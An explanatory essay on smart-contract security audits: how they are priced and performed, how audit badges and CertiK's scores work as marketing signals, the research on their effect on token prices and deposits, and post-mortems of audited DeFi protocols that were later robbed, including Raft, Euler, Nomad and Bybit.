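# Smart-contract security audits as marketing badges, and what they suggest for AI evaluation

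## What a smart-contract audit is and who pays for it

A smart-contract audit is a paid review, by an outside firm, of the code behind a financial service that runs on a blockchain. The firm looks for flaws that a thief could use and reports what it finds. The team that built the service picks the firm, pays the fee, and usually publishes the report, in part to persuade strangers to deposit money. Most of these audits are voluntary, and nobody licenses the auditors. Outside testing of AI models raises the same question of who should pay the assessor. Researchers studying the crypto market have the advantage of a public record of which audited services were later robbed.

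### The code and the money in it

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. The computers group transactions into blocks, agree on the order of the blocks and link each one cryptographically to the block before it, which makes altering an old entry prohibitively expensive. Anyone can read the whole record. The technique came into use in 2009 with Bitcoin. Later blockchains, of which Ethereum is the most widely used for finance, store programs as well as payments. These programs are called smart contracts. They hold and move assets by fixed rules, and their developers usually cannot change them after deployment. S&P Global (2026), the financial-data and credit-rating company, gives the example of a money-market fund whose smart contract issues new fund tokens when an investor subscribes and processes redemptions automatically.

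Decentralized finance, or DeFi, is lending, trading and other financial services that smart contracts run instead of banks or brokers. A protocol is one such service and the team behind it, and it can use anywhere from one smart contract to several thousand. Total value locked, the dollar value of the assets users have deposited, is the usual measure of a protocol's size. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025), a draft study that matches thousands of audit reports to the protocols they cover, likens it to a bank's total deposits. Across DeFi, total value locked peaked at about $179 billion in November 2021, according to *Adaptive Plan-Execute Framework for Smart Contract Security Auditing* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

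Anyone can deploy a smart contract on a public blockchain without permission or training. The code is normally public, so thieves can study it for as long as they like. If they find a flaw and exploit it, the program executes the theft like any other transaction, and no bank can reverse the payment. The users whose deposits were stolen bear most of the loss. The protocol may also lose its own funds, either directly or because the team decides to compensate users.

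The typical loss from a theft is less certain than sellers of security services suggest. Landsman and colleagues put the average above $20 million. Sherlock's *Smart Contract Audit Pricing* (2026), a guide from a firm that sells audits, gives about $1.9 million per exploit over the past four years. An exploit is an attack that takes assets by using a flaw in a protocol's code, design or operation. The tenfold gap is probably due to differences in which attacks each list includes, and a few enormous thefts also pull any average upward. Total losses are large by either count. Using the public tracker DeFiLlama, Landsman and colleagues count about $8.2 billion in losses between 2016 and July 2025, including $3.3 billion in 2022.

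Accounts of these thefts often mention three DeFi mechanisms. A flash loan is a large loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction, so an attacker needs almost no capital of their own. An oracle supplies a smart contract with outside data, mostly prices. A bridge moves assets or messages from one blockchain to another.

### One audit from start to finish

An audit begins with a quote, which depends on the scope, meaning the exact files and version of the code that the firm will read. Most firms price by the number of lines, excluding comments. A team can contact firms individually or use a marketplace. Avalanche's *Areta*, a guide for developers on the Avalanche blockchain, describes a marketplace where the team submits its project once and vetted firms reply with competing offers on price and timing. The marketplace is free for the team and earns its money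 from the auditors.

How long an audit takes depends largely on the size of the code. For audits in which many reviewers work at once, Sherlock allows about 3 days for 500 lines, 18 days for 3,000 and 38 days for 6,000. It says conventional firms take about as long when they have staff available. Landsman and colleagues say a firm's audit usually takes two to four weeks, though rounds of repair can stretch the whole process to months.

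The firm's team usually has two to four people. They read the source code line by line alongside the project's technical papers, looking for known kinds of mistake and checking that the program does what its designers intended. They then use software to scan the code for unsafe patterns without running it (static analysis), and after that they run the code in a controlled environment and watch how it behaves (dynamic analysis). *DeFi Auditing*, by Feng, Hitsch and colleagues, reviews 45 audit reports from nine firms and finds the same division between manual reading and work with tools.

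Automated tools are not enough for an audit on their own. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 37 widely used automated detectors missed more than 80% of 516 exploitable flaws in real contracts. Language models have done better in some tests. Landsman and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a set of contracts with known flaws; it flagged 84% of the flaws, and about 12% of its warnings were false. The test was easier than an audit because the contracts came from public repositories and contained well-catalogued types of error, but the model is also several generations old. Some teams run automated scans before the auditors arrive. *Proactive Security for Uniswap v4 Builders* (Abolfathi, 2025) lists four scanning products offered to developers who build on Uniswap, the largest exchange in DeFi.

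For the most important parts of the code, some firms add formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program satisfies a stated property, for instance that no user can withdraw more than their balance. The proof covers only the properties that someone thought to write down.

Auditors also ask whether a user could profit at others' expense while following the rules. In a lending protocol, this means checking how the contract sets interest rates and how much collateral it requires. The audit firm OpenZeppelin reported that a trader on Uniswap could bundle very large trades with a release of the accumulated fees and so underpay for them, at a cost to holders of Uniswap's own token. To judge whether this would be worthwhile for a trader, the auditors added up the trading fees in each of the last 100,000 blocks and found that about 15% generated more than $10,000. Because the loss requires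 no programming error, a tool that scans for bad code would be unlikely to catch it.

The auditors then grade each finding by severity, from critical down to low, explain it and suggest a repair. The industry has no common grading standard, so one firm's "high" may not match another's. The project's developers make the repairs, and the auditors check the new code, sometimes several times. Sherlock says that almost every protocol needs at least one such round. The auditors cannot require a repair, and Feng and colleagues found robbed projects whose owners had left a reported flaw in place.

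The final report sets out the scope, the findings and what the team did about each. A careful report also lists what the auditors took on trust, so readers can see which dangers the review did not cover. OpenZeppelin (2023), reviewing a Uniswap service in which outside firms compete to fill a customer's order, noted that the design relies on these firms to behave properly and always offer their best price, and that Uniswap's developers would vet them for the time being. It also noted who would control the contract that handles the fees. The protocol or the auditor publishes most reports, but neither has to, and some audits of smaller protocols stay private.

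### What an audit costs

In Sherlock's survey of quotes from 2025 and early 2026, prices range from about $5,000 for a simple token to more than $250,000 for a system that spans several blockchains. Most DeFi protocols pay between $25,000 and $100,000. *What Smart Contract Audits Actually Cost*, by Zealynx, another audit firm, gives a roughly similar $50,000 to $100,000 for a standard protocol, but $150,000 to $500,000 or more for bridges and other complex systems. These are asking prices reported by firms that sell audits, and neither firm publishes the underlying invoices. Wei and colleagues, who are academics, gave a lower range in 2025, from $5,000 to a little over $50,000.

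Within those ranges, Sherlock reports quotes from $15,000 to $150,000 for code that does much the same thing. Code in a less common programming language costs more because fewer people can review it. The premium is 25 to 40% for programs on the Solana blockchain and can exceed 100% for code that relies on advanced cryptography. A rushed job adds 20 to 40%, and each re-check after fixes adds $5,000 to $20,000. Part of the price pays for the firm's name, which matters to investors and exchanges however deep the review is.

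An audit costs more when the code changes. Sherlock's *Smart Contract Audit Cost in 2027* describes a mid-sized protocol whose costs rise from a $60,000 quote to more than $100,000 once the team rewrites code during the audit or asks for a second review. A team with a launch date and a fixed budget therefore has a reason to keep the scope narrow and skip the second review.

### How it differs from a financial audit

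In both an accountant's audit of a company's books and a security firm's audit of code, an outside party examines the client's work for a fee that generally does not depend on the result. Landsman and colleagues describe how far the two differ beyond that.

| | Audit of financial statements | Smart-contract audit |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Auditors need one, and must keep up their training | None exists |
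| Standards | Regulators and professional bodies enforce them | No generally accepted set |
| Legal duty | The law often requires companies to have an audit | Usually voluntary, as is publication |
| Liability | Well-defined rules | No comparable settled rules |
| Timing | After the end of the financial year | Before launch or a major upgrade |
| Result | A standard opinion on the accounts | A list of flaws, with grades and repairs |

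For someone deciding whether to deposit money, the last row probably matters most. A financial auditor states in a standard form whether the accounts present the company's position fairly, but a smart-contract auditor gives no such verdict. A report that lists thirty flaws, with repairs for all of them, may describe a safer protocol than a report that lists two, and the reader has to work out whether it does. Timing matters too, because a company's auditor reviews a year that has ended, whereas the security firm tries to foresee attacks on a program that has not yet held any money and that its developers may later extend.

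Landsman and colleagues see a resemblance between DeFi and American banking before the First World War. Banks then voluntarily published accounts and hired auditors, and some states supervised the banks. Repeated runs and panics still led the federal government to intervene, starting with the Federal Reserve Act of 1913. Landsman and colleagues leave open whether DeFi will go the same way.

### The firms and their clients

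The number of smart-contract auditors grew from a handful in 2020 to more than a hundred by August 2025. Landsman and colleagues studied 4,108 protocols that launched between January 2020 and January 2025 and found that 46% had hired an audit firm before launch. Top-tier auditors reviewed 23% of the protocols and other firms reviewed 24%, which add up to slightly more than 46% either because of rounding or because some protocols hired both. Another table in the same draft covers 4,569 protocols, of which 45% had an audit, so the share of audited protocols seems more certain than the sample size.

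Landsman and colleagues call an audit firm "top-tier" if it is one of the three with the largest share of newly launched protocols over the preceding six months. They use the label as a proxy for quality, though market share may not reflect quality. CertiK, PeckShield and Hacken were the top three at first, and Halborn, Quantstamp and SlowMist joined the leaders later. Depending on the period, the largest firms together audited between 17% and 53% of all the smart contracts in the study.

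The audit firms' backgrounds are mostly in computer security. Professors from Columbia and Yale founded CertiK, which is based in New York and known for formal verification. PeckShield, in Hangzhou, drew its staff from companies such as Microsoft, Intel and Alibaba. Hacken is based in Estonia, has Ukrainian roots and claims more than a thousand clients. Halborn is in Miami, Quantstamp in San Francisco and SlowMist in Xiamen. Several of the firms also sell services besides audits. PeckShield and SlowMist, for example, trace stolen funds.

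On 26 October 2026, S&P Global completed its purchase of OpenZeppelin, a smart-contract auditor founded in 2015 that reports more than 900 engagements. OpenZeppelin keeps its name, and its founder now reports to the president of S&P Global Ratings, the division that rates borrowers' credit, mostly for fees the borrowers pay.

Bug bounties and audit contests compete with the audit firms or supplement them. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw, with larger sums for more serious ones. In an audit contest, dozens of independent reviewers examine the same code for a few days and share a prize pool according to what they find.

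The team whose code is under review usually pays for the audit. A partial exception is a security fund to which the Uniswap Foundation, which funds work on the Uniswap exchange, committed $1.2 million in October 2024. The fund pays up to the full cost of an audit for teams that build on the exchange. Abolfathi reports that by September 2025 it had taken on at least 22 auditors and spent more than the original $1.2 million. *Uniswap Foundation Security Fund (UFSF)*, an announcement thread, puts the number of projects it had helped by early 2026 at over 25. Each team still collects quotes and chooses its own auditor from the fund's approved pool, even when the fund covers the whole bill. Under either arrangement, the people who later deposit money have no part in the choice.

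## How an audit becomes a badge

The word "audited" on a project's website can refer to three things. The review is the auditors' work on the code, and the report is the document that records it. The badge is any short public sign that a review took place, such as the audit firm's logo, a score, a listing on the firm's website or the words "audited by". The project's team uses the review to fix its code, and a programmer can look up a particular risk in the report. A depositor who cannot read code will probably rely on the badge, which contains the least information.

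Audit reports can be very specific. In 2019 the audit firm Trail of Bits examined Aave, a lending protocol, and listed 15 issues. One serious issue was that any user could call the function that updates a borrower's information, which might have let an attacker tamper with other people's records. Bourveau, Brendel and Schoenfeld (2023), in *Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Assurance*, take this example from 5,343 reports issued between 2017 and mid-2022. The average report was 17 pages long and covered about 20 specific checks on the code.

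### What the badge leaves out

An audit covers only the files in its scope, but a badge attaches to a whole project. A team may pay for a review of its main contracts and leave out a bridge or the part that sets prices, and the badge on its home page looks the same as if the audit had covered everything. The code can also change after the auditors finish. When CertiK launched a badge to deal with this problem, it wrote that the code its auditors read does not always match the code on the blockchain, and in some cases never does, because teams can still edit it.

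The badge also omits what the team did about the findings. One profile on CertiK's public site lists 32 findings from a 2025 audit, one of them critical, and shows that the team resolved 29. It also gives a cryptographic fingerprint for each file, so anyone can check whether they are looking at the audited code. Another CertiK profile, which carries a bronze badge for the project's team, marks the audit "Completed" and the report "Non Disclosed". Visitors can see that the auditors delivered their final report in August 2025, but not whether it listed a critical flaw or whether anyone repaired it.

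A badge also doesn't show how thorough the audit was, because clients of low-cost auditors and more thorough ones can both call themselves audited. In the sample that Bourveau and colleagues collected, TechRate, a low-cost firm whose prices started at $250, did close to 30% of the audits, more than any other auditor. Its reports almost never listed a problem. By contrast, CertiK's audit of a trading protocol called 1inch Mooniswap took two people 15 days, filled 49 pages and produced 36 findings, none of them major.

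### CertiK's scores and badges

According to its own pages, CertiK launched its first badges as "a public symbol of trust". One certified that a project used the firm's monitoring service, and another that its team had passed an identity check. CertiK also created badges for projects with a security score in the top 10% and for the most-followed projects on its site, so a project could earn one by being popular.

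The score runs from 0 to 100 and may come with a letter grade from AAA downwards, like a credit rating. CertiK's *Skynet Score Methodology* sets out six categories, of which code security counts most. Within code security, the number and quality of a project's audits, the findings and the repairs all have a high weight. The share of the live code that auditors have reviewed and how recently they reviewed it have a medium-to-high weight, as do the token's market capitalisation and trading volume in a separate category. Follower counts, news coverage and likes on CertiK's own site also contribute. An audit announcement that lifts a token's price could therefore raise the score a second time through the market category.

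CertiK keeps the exact algorithm secret and rescales the scores every day to fit a chosen distribution, so a project's score can change when nothing about the project has. It says projects with consistently low scores may be more likely to suffer a breach, but it gives no figures with that claim. It also says it cannot see undisclosed audits or how a team guards its private keys, the secret codes that control its accounts. CertiK says it scores clients and non-clients the same way, but outsiders cannot test that while the algorithm is secret.

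Very different projects can get the same overall score. In a sample record that CertiK publishes for software developers, a project scores 93 out of 100 for community trust and 30 for code security. Its overall score is about 44, a grade of C. The low grade is a fair warning here, but a reader who sees only the C cannot tell whether the weakness is in the code or in thin trading.

One example is CertiK's *Skynet for Web3 Projects*, a page for teams that might buy its services. (Skynet is CertiK's site for scores and rankings, and Web3 is a trade name for services built on blockchains.) CertiK presents security there as a "distribution signal", something that helps a project get noticed and listed. It says its scores and audit badges can appear inside Binance Wallet, OKX Wallet, CoinMarketCap and CoinGecko, where people hold tokens or look up their prices. Many people who see a score may never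 visit CertiK's site or open a report. CertiK also offers Skynet Boost, a service that displays a project's audit progress and badges more prominently and adds joint marketing. CertiK describes the service as a way to raise visibility and says it does not guarantee a ranking.

The team-verification badge covers a project's team, not its code. Its older name, the KYC badge, comes from the "know your customer" checks that banks run on new clients. Team members submit identity documents, fill in a questionnaire about their roles and appear on a recorded video call, and investigators review the material. The names stay private, so the public learns only that CertiK knows who the team is. This could deter a rug pull, in which insiders steal users' money, because the police would have a starting point for an investigation.

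CertiK lists marketing among the badge's benefits. It announces the teams that pass but not those that fail, which forfeit the fee and may apply again after 60 days. A depositor therefore cannot tell whether a team without a badge failed or never applied.

CertiK's sales page for its badge promises more than its legal terms do. The page, *How to Build Trust and Demonstrate Integrity with KYC For Project Teams*, says CertiK reassesses teams every 90 days, so the badge "represents current and active compliance and security status". CertiK's *Disclaimer* says the date on a badge is the day the checks ended, and that readers may not infer any later check from it. It also warns that developers may have given false or incomplete information, that they may still act maliciously and that CertiK may fail to spot a deepfake. It adds, in capital letters, that the badge "is not a guarantee for safety"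 and that CertiK accepts no liability for losses. CertiK may well do the 90-day reviews, but the disclaimer gives depositors no right to rely on them.

Clients then make their own claims about the badge. RYO (2024), a token project, announced that it had received a bronze badge, the lowest of the three grades, and said that the badge "ensures transparency and accountability" and reduces the risk of fraud. In its disclaimer, CertiK promises only that it made commercially reasonable efforts to complete its procedures on a given date.

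CertiK's Verified Contract badge comes closest to restoring what the other badges lose. After an audit, the client gives CertiK a link to the code it has put on the blockchain. If that code matches the version the auditors read, CertiK publishes the badge and shows which contracts on which blockchain it covers. This solves the problem of teams swapping the code between audit and launch. But CertiK does not offer the badge for proxy contracts, where changing the code later is easiest. A proxy contract keeps one permanent address for users and passes their requests to a second contract, which the team can replace. Teams use proxies so that they can upgrade a program that nobody could otherwise change.

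### Forged badges

Fraudsters can easily copy an auditor's logo. CertiK describes a site called Wixpool, which posed as a crypto-mining business, displayed a false CertiK audit and took its users' deposits. A project called Lymex listed CertiK as its auditor and then vanished with about $300,000. Lymex had applied to CertiK but failed the identity check, so CertiK never audited it. Other fraudsters have posed as CertiK staff, and one persuaded a project owner to send money to an address the impostor controlled.

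CertiK asks hosting companies to take such sites down and tells users to look up any claimed audit on its own site. Because a plain image proves nothing, it also created an emblem that projects can embed in their web pages and that links back to CertiK. These checks help only the users who make them. CertiK's policy of announcing only successes also has a drawback. In the Lymex case, CertiK had reason to distrust the team, but a user who searched for Lymex would ordinarily have found no entry and no warning.

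### What a badge earns

Bourveau and colleagues measured how the price of a project's token moved when its audit report came out. Their 2023 draft used 483 reports from 272 projects and found that prices rose about 10% more than the market over two days. The published version uses 303 report releases and finds smaller gains, between 2.8% and 4.6% over periods of up to five days. After subtracting Bitcoin's price change over the same days, the gains are 2.2% to 3.4%, and one of the three is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For the median project, with a market value of $37 million, a 2.8% rise comes to about $1 million, and most audits cost a small fraction of that.

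The number of flaws listed in the report made no measurable difference to the price. Buyers may have reacted to the audit itself and ignored its contents. But a long list of flaws can also be a sign of a thorough search, so its good and bad implications could have cancelled out. Some features of the report did seem to matter, since the gain was statistically clear only for reports that cited an outside guideline, such as a public catalogue of known weaknesses. Projects that had already been attacked gained nothing on average, but there may have been too few of them to show an effect.

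These figures probably overstate how much an ordinary project gains from an audit. Price records exist only for the larger tokens, and teams choose when to publish, so a release may coincide with other good news or an advertising campaign. Bitcoin is also a rough benchmark, because many small tokens rise faster than Bitcoin in a boom, and most of the reports date from 2021 and 2022, a period that included a boom.

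Audited protocols also tend to hold more deposits. *Auditing decentralized finance* (Bhambhwani and Huang, 2023) studied 316 of the largest protocols and found that the first audit was associated with about $35 million more in deposits and each later audit with $9 million more. This comparison cannot show that the audits attracted the money, since large protocols can afford more of them. *The Role of Auditor Reputation in an Emerging Audit Marketplace* (Knechel, Maex and Park, 2025) has a better design because it also uses the timing of audits within each protocol, and it finds that deposits grow after an audit. The benefit depends on both the quality of the auditor's work and the engagement the auditor attracts on Twitter, and is largest when an auditor has both, so clients are partly paying for the auditor's publicity.

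Users are less impressed by audits than the prices imply. When Feng and colleagues interviewed DeFi users, most said audits were necessary but did not work well enough. They thought audits help people without technical training and show that a team cares about security, but complained that the findings were hard to understand, that reports were incomplete or too abstract, and that audit firms varied in quality. Few knew what auditors do. Users who want reassurance may try to read the report, give up and rely on the badge instead. The interviews cannot show how common this is.

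Project teams appear to recognize the value of reassurance. Landsman and colleagues find that a protocol is more likely to choose a top-tier auditor if it has many Twitter followers, a listing on an exchange or a greater need for outside funding. They also find that after six major DeFi thefts, protocols that rely on oracles became about 5 percentage points more likely than others to hire a top-tier auditor before launch, a rise of roughly 22% over the usual rate. Fear of theft and the wish to calm depositors would both produce that pattern, and their effects cannot be separated in the data.

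In August 2022 the FBI published a notice about thefts from DeFi platforms. It advised investors to check whether independent auditors had reviewed a platform's code at least once, and warned them about investment pools that give people very little time to join and rush out smart contracts without an audit. This was sensible advice for choosing between a reviewed platform and an unreviewed one. But an investor could follow it by finding a badge, even if the project had bought only a $250 audit. Landsman and colleagues treat the notice as an outside event that raised demand for audits, and use it in testing whether audits reduce theft.

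### When a badge is informative

A badge tells a depositor something only if safe projects are more likely to have one than unsafe projects. Let s be the share of projects that are safe, a the rate at which safe projects buy a badge and b the rate at which unsafe projects do. The probability that a project with a badge is safe is then

P(safe given badge) = s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

The fraction is the share of all projects that are safe and have a badge, divided by the share that have a badge.

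Suppose there are 1,000 projects, of which 900 are safe (s = 0.9), and half of the safe ones, 450, buy a badge (a = 0.5). If half of the 100 unsafe projects also buy one (b = 0.5), 90% of the 500 badge holders are safe. That is the same share as among all projects, so a depositor learns nothing from the badge. If three-quarters of the unsafe projects buy a badge (b = 0.75), 450 of the 525 holders are safe, or about 86%. Among the projects without a badge, 450 of 475 are safe, or about 95%, so depositors who looked for the badge would do worse than those who avoided it.

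| Unsafe projects that buy a badge | Holders that are safe | Projects without a badge that are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 75% | 86% | 95% |

Unsafe projects often have more to gain from reassurance, so b could be higher than a. A fraudster may expect to steal millions within weeks, which makes a few hundred or even several thousand dollars for a logo a small expense. A careful, well-known team may not need one. Honest projects can also be unsafe because their designs are complicated, and Landsman and colleagues find that protocols with oracles or with code on several blockchains are more likely to hire an auditor. However, auditors lower b when they turn bad clients away or report their flaws in public. For rug pulls, an identity check probably lowers b more than a code audit does, since a thief has a strong reason not to show his face on a recorded call.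 But a team that fails with one firm can go to a cheaper one.

Outside pressure raises both rates. CertiK has urged influencers to make its team badge "an absolute requirement" for any partnership, and to ask for its full audit as well. It told them that refusal is a sign that a team only wants to take the money. If every promoter, exchange and investor insisted on a badge, every project that wanted users would buy one. Both a and b would then be close to 1, and the formula would give roughly s, the share of safe projects in the whole market. The badge would no longer help anyone choose between projects, so the demand could do good only through the reviews themselves.

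Something similar happened with website trust seals before DeFi existed. Online shops displayed these seals to show that they respected their customers' privacy or dealt with them honestly. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), by the Harvard Business School economist Benjamin Edelman, compared sites with and without seals, using an independent database of test results for spam, unwanted software and similar abuses. Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known issuer, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The difference remained among complex commercial sites alone, which have more ways to misbehave and more reason to want a seal.

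Edelman's explanation was that TRUSTe did little to verify what applicants told it, so the seal attracted the sites that most needed one. A rival programme, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements, and its seal carried a little positive information. Edelman's result fits the last row of the table above, but it does not establish that crypto badges work the same way. TRUSTe mostly checked a site's stated policies, whereas a code auditor looks for flaws and often gets them repaired.

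### The case for badges

The formula treats each project as safe or unsafe from the start and leaves out repairs, which are the best argument for badges. In the example with 75 unsafe badge holders, suppose auditors found every dangerous flaw in 50 of them and the teams fixed all those flaws. Then 500 of the 525 badge holders would be safe, about 95%, which is slightly higher than the share among projects without a badge. The audits would have made 50 projects safe, even though depositors could learn almost nothing from the badge. Auditors would have to help make nearly two-thirds of their unsafe clients safe just to bring badge holders level with the rest, so a simple comparison of the two groups could make useful audits look worthless.

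Badges also give teams a reason to pay for audits. Audits are voluntary, and a team short of time and money might skip one if the only reward were a smaller chance of a future theft, especially since users would bear most of the loss. With a badge, the team can expect a higher token price and more deposits within days or weeks. The audits also lead to some improvements in the code. In the published version of the study of token prices, clients had fixed about two-thirds of the major problems auditors found by the time the audit report came out.

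If the market rewards a project simply for having been audited, a team can get much of the gain by buying the cheapest audit. CertiK's score works against this because it takes into account the share of live code that auditors have covered, the age of the last audit and the findings that remain open. A team that wants a higher score therefore has a reason to commission another audit after it changes its code, or to fix the open findings.

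Finally, a team that wants to advertise an audit has a reason to publish the report. Depositors may not read it, but rival developers, journalists and bounty hunters can. If the protocol later loses its users' money, anyone can check whether the auditors had looked at the part that failed. The studies of this market use thousands of reports, many of which teams released to impress depositors.

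## How audited protocols came to be robbed

In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026) examined 218 crypto thefts between January 2022 and March 2026. Nearly half of them, 105, hit projects with at least one public audit.

The audits failed to prevent these thefts for different reasons. Sometimes the auditors read the faulty code and missed the flaw. Sometimes the flaw was in code that most of the project's auditors had not been asked to read, or that the team rewrote after the review. In other cases the thieves left the code alone and stole the keys or deceived the people who controlled the money. More careful reading might have caught the first kind of flaw, and a wider scope or another check before launch might have caught the others. But even a thorough review of smart contracts cannot prevent the theft of keys.

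### Flaws that auditors read and missed

Raft was a protocol that issued a stablecoin, a token meant to stay at one dollar, to users who deposited a form of ether as collateral. In November 2023 an attacker exploited a rounding error to create stablecoins without enough collateral behind them. Raft recorded each user's collateral as shares and rounded fractions of a share up. The attacker sent a large borrowed sum to the contract, which raised the value of every share, and then made a series of tiny deposits. If a share is worth 100 units of collateral, a contract that rounds up credits a deposit of one unit as a whole share. The attacker repeated this until the shares could support millions of new stablecoins, and then sold them.

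According to Raft's post-mortem, quoted in Blockworks' *Latest DeFi exploits show audits are no guarantee*, Trail of Bits and Hats Finance had both audited the contracts the attacker used, and neither found the flaw. Two smaller reviewers, Curious Apple and Aviggiano, also worked on Raft's code that year. Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin told Blockworks that changes after the audit were not the problem in this case, so comparing the live code with the audited code would not have warned depositors.

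Trail of Bits missed the flaw, but Lewellen also pointed out that it had advised Raft to improve its testing and verification. A depositor could have read that advice as a warning, but the badge did not include it. Raft's final recovery plan repaid its users 42% of their losses.

The exchange KyberSwap lost about $48 million on 23 November 2023, two weeks after the Raft theft. Its operator pointed to reviews by the firm ChainSecurity, an independent researcher known as 100proof, and contestants in an audit contest run by Sherlock. It is less clear than in Raft's case that each of them had read the function that failed. Blockworks describes the attack as unusually sophisticated, which may explain why so many reviewers missed the flaw.

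Even an old protocol with many auditors can fail this way. In November 2025, a thief exploited a rounding error to take more than $100 million from Balancer, one of the older exchanges in DeFi, although several leading firms had reviewed its code over the previous four years. A list of those firms doesn't show whether any of them had read the faulty calculation in the emptied pools.

### Code that most of the auditors never saw

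Euler, a lending protocol that had seemed careful about security, lost about $197 million in a theft on 13 March 2023. One of its founders, writing for Euler afterward, said the team had paid for far more audits than was normal in the industry and had offered $1 million to anyone who reported a critical flaw. Before the theft, Halborn had reviewed 23 of Euler's contracts, and Euler had announced that the auditors found nothing above low risk.

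The flaw was introduced while fixing another bug. Roughly a year before the theft, someone reported through the bug bounty that a thief could steal the first deposit in a new Euler market, which every earlier auditor had missed. Euler's patch did not work for some existing markets, so the developers added a function for those called donateToReserves, which let users give part of their deposits to the protocol's reserves. The developers sent the change to their most recent auditor, and it went live by July 2022. The new function did not check that donors still had enough collateral to cover their debts.

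That check matters because of how lending protocols deal with bad loans. When a borrower's collateral falls too low, anyone may take over the debt and receive the collateral at a discount, a process called liquidation. Verma, in *Euler Finance Exploit Analysis*, and Rekt's *Euler Finance*, an article on a site that chronicles crypto thefts, describe the attack in much the same way:

1. The attacker took out a flash loan and deposited the money in Euler.
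2. Using Euler's own borrowing features, the attacker built up a very large position with a very large debt.
3. The attacker donated much of the collateral to the reserves, which left the account owing more than it held.
4. A second contract under the attacker's control liquidated the first, took the collateral at a discount and withdrew it as ordinary coins.

The attacker repaid the flash loan and kept the difference. The first account had nothing left to repay its debt, so Euler's other depositors bore the loss.

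Six firms are commonly said to have audited Euler in ten engagements, only one of which had the faulty function in scope. The count of six is consistent with Euler's public list, *Audits*, which names Halborn, Solidified, ZK Labs, Certora and Sherlock and mentions Omniscia's review of a separate contract. The auditors' statements support the claim about scope. According to CryptoPotato, Omniscia said that none of its audits covered the function and that another outside audit had approved it. The Block's *Crypto auditor Sherlock to pay out $4.5 million to Euler Finance* (2023) reports that Sherlock, which had both audited and insured Euler, agreed to pay for a flaw it had missed. I would treat the figure of ten engagements as unconfirmed, but it matters less than the timing, because reviews that ended before the summer of 2022 could not have covered a function that did not exist yet.

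In the first hours after the theft, some people claimed on social media that the function was unaudited. Euler denied this, and Sherlock's admission supports the denial. Sherlock had reviewed the function and missed its flaw, as Raft's auditors had missed the one in Raft, so Euler is partly a case of a missed flaw. Sherlock also had a financial reason to be careful, because its own insurance fund would have to pay. The flaw then stayed in public view for eight months without anyone claiming the $1 million bounty.

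Luckily for Euler's users, the attacker returned assets over the next three weeks that were by then worth about $240 million, because the price of ether had risen.

### Code that changed after the review

Nomad operated a bridge, which locked a user's tokens on one blockchain and issued equivalent tokens on another. To do this safely, the bridge had to tell genuine messages from forged ones. A contract called Replica checked the messages, according to Immunefi's *Hack Analysis*.

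The audit firm Quantstamp reviewed Nomad in June 2022 and reported a weakness close to the one thieves later used. Rekt's *Nomad Bridge* quotes the auditors' comment on the team's reply: "We believe the Nomad team has misunderstood the issue". *In the Matter of Illusory Systems, Inc*, the US Federal Trade Commission's complaint against the company behind Nomad, alleges that Nomad introduced new and poorly tested code that month in response to a security audit.

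The new code went wrong because Nomad had put zero on Replica's list of accepted fingerprints when it set up the contract. Each fingerprint is meant to stand for a batch of checked messages, but the program also returns zero when it looks up a message that nobody has checked. After the update of 21 June, Replica would look up an unchecked message, get zero, find zero on the list and let the message through. Anyone could then tell the bridge to release money, as long as they didn't reuse an old message.

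On 1 August 2022 someone exploited the flaw in Nomad's bridge. Others copied the transaction, and within hours hundreds of near-identical messages had emptied the bridge of about $186 million. The FTC says Nomad first heard of the problem from a social media user and that its lead engineers initially debated whether the user's screenshots were fake. The bridge had no emergency switch to stop the withdrawals. Some of those who took money were "white hat" hackers who wanted to keep it from the thieves. Nomad recovered about $37.5 million, but users still lost more than $100 million.

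Nomad had advertised itself as "security-first", and its chief executive had told the public "We're secure... period". The FTC's complaint is about those claims and Nomad's own practices, not Quantstamp's work. According to Bloomberg Government's *Blockchain Firm Agrees to Pay Victims of Hack in FTC Settlement* (2025), Nomad's operator agreed to return money to customers and set up a security programme, without admitting or denying the allegations.

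The usual evidence that the code changed is that only 18.6% of the live Replica file matched the audited version. That figure comes from Tong's *You Could Have Found the Nomad Hack*, not from Nomad or Quantstamp. Tong compared the two versions with a tool built by Zellic, an audit firm that was promoting the tool at the time. Tong also found large differences in the functions that check whether a message is genuine. Those differences matter more than the percentage, because a file could match its audited version almost entirely and still have a new flaw in one line.

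Tong relays Quantstamp's claim that the faulty code appeared after its audit had begun, which is compatible with the FTC's claim that Nomad wrote the code in response to an audit. Auditors report a weakness, developers hurriedly rewrite the code, and the new version goes live with less scrutiny than the old one. Euler's flaw was introduced in much the same way, and a second check would have cost a tiny fraction of what either protocol lost.

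A second check might not have been enough for Nomad. CertiK's *Nomad Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* argues that auditors would have struggled to find this flaw because a conventional audit assumes the team will enter correct settings when it deploys a contract. That is a fair account of normal practice, but it is also a reason for auditors to check the live contract and its settings, since the flaw could not have been exploited without the zero on the list.

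People also disagree about whether to call Nomad audited. Tong says 15 of the 20 largest thefts on Rekt's ranking were unaudited, and includes Nomad because the code that failed had not been reviewed. Beyer counts Nomad among his 105 audited victims because the project had an audit. Both labels are defensible, and a firm that sells audits can make its record look better or worse by choosing between them.

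### Thefts that bypassed the code

In February 2025 thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a centralised exchange, which holds its customers' assets much as a bank would. It is the largest single cryptocurrency theft on record. Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet, a smart contract that releases funds only after several people approve, so a thief cannot succeed through one dishonest or careless employee alone.

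According to Beyer, the thieves used targeted phishing, in which an attacker tricks particular people into helping, to compromise the process by which Bybit's staff approved transactions. The signers then approved a disguised request for an upgrade that replaced the program controlling the wallet, which let the thieves move the money. The wallet's contract had been audited, but the interface on which the signers read and approved requests had not. The contract followed its rules throughout and released the money because the right people had signed.

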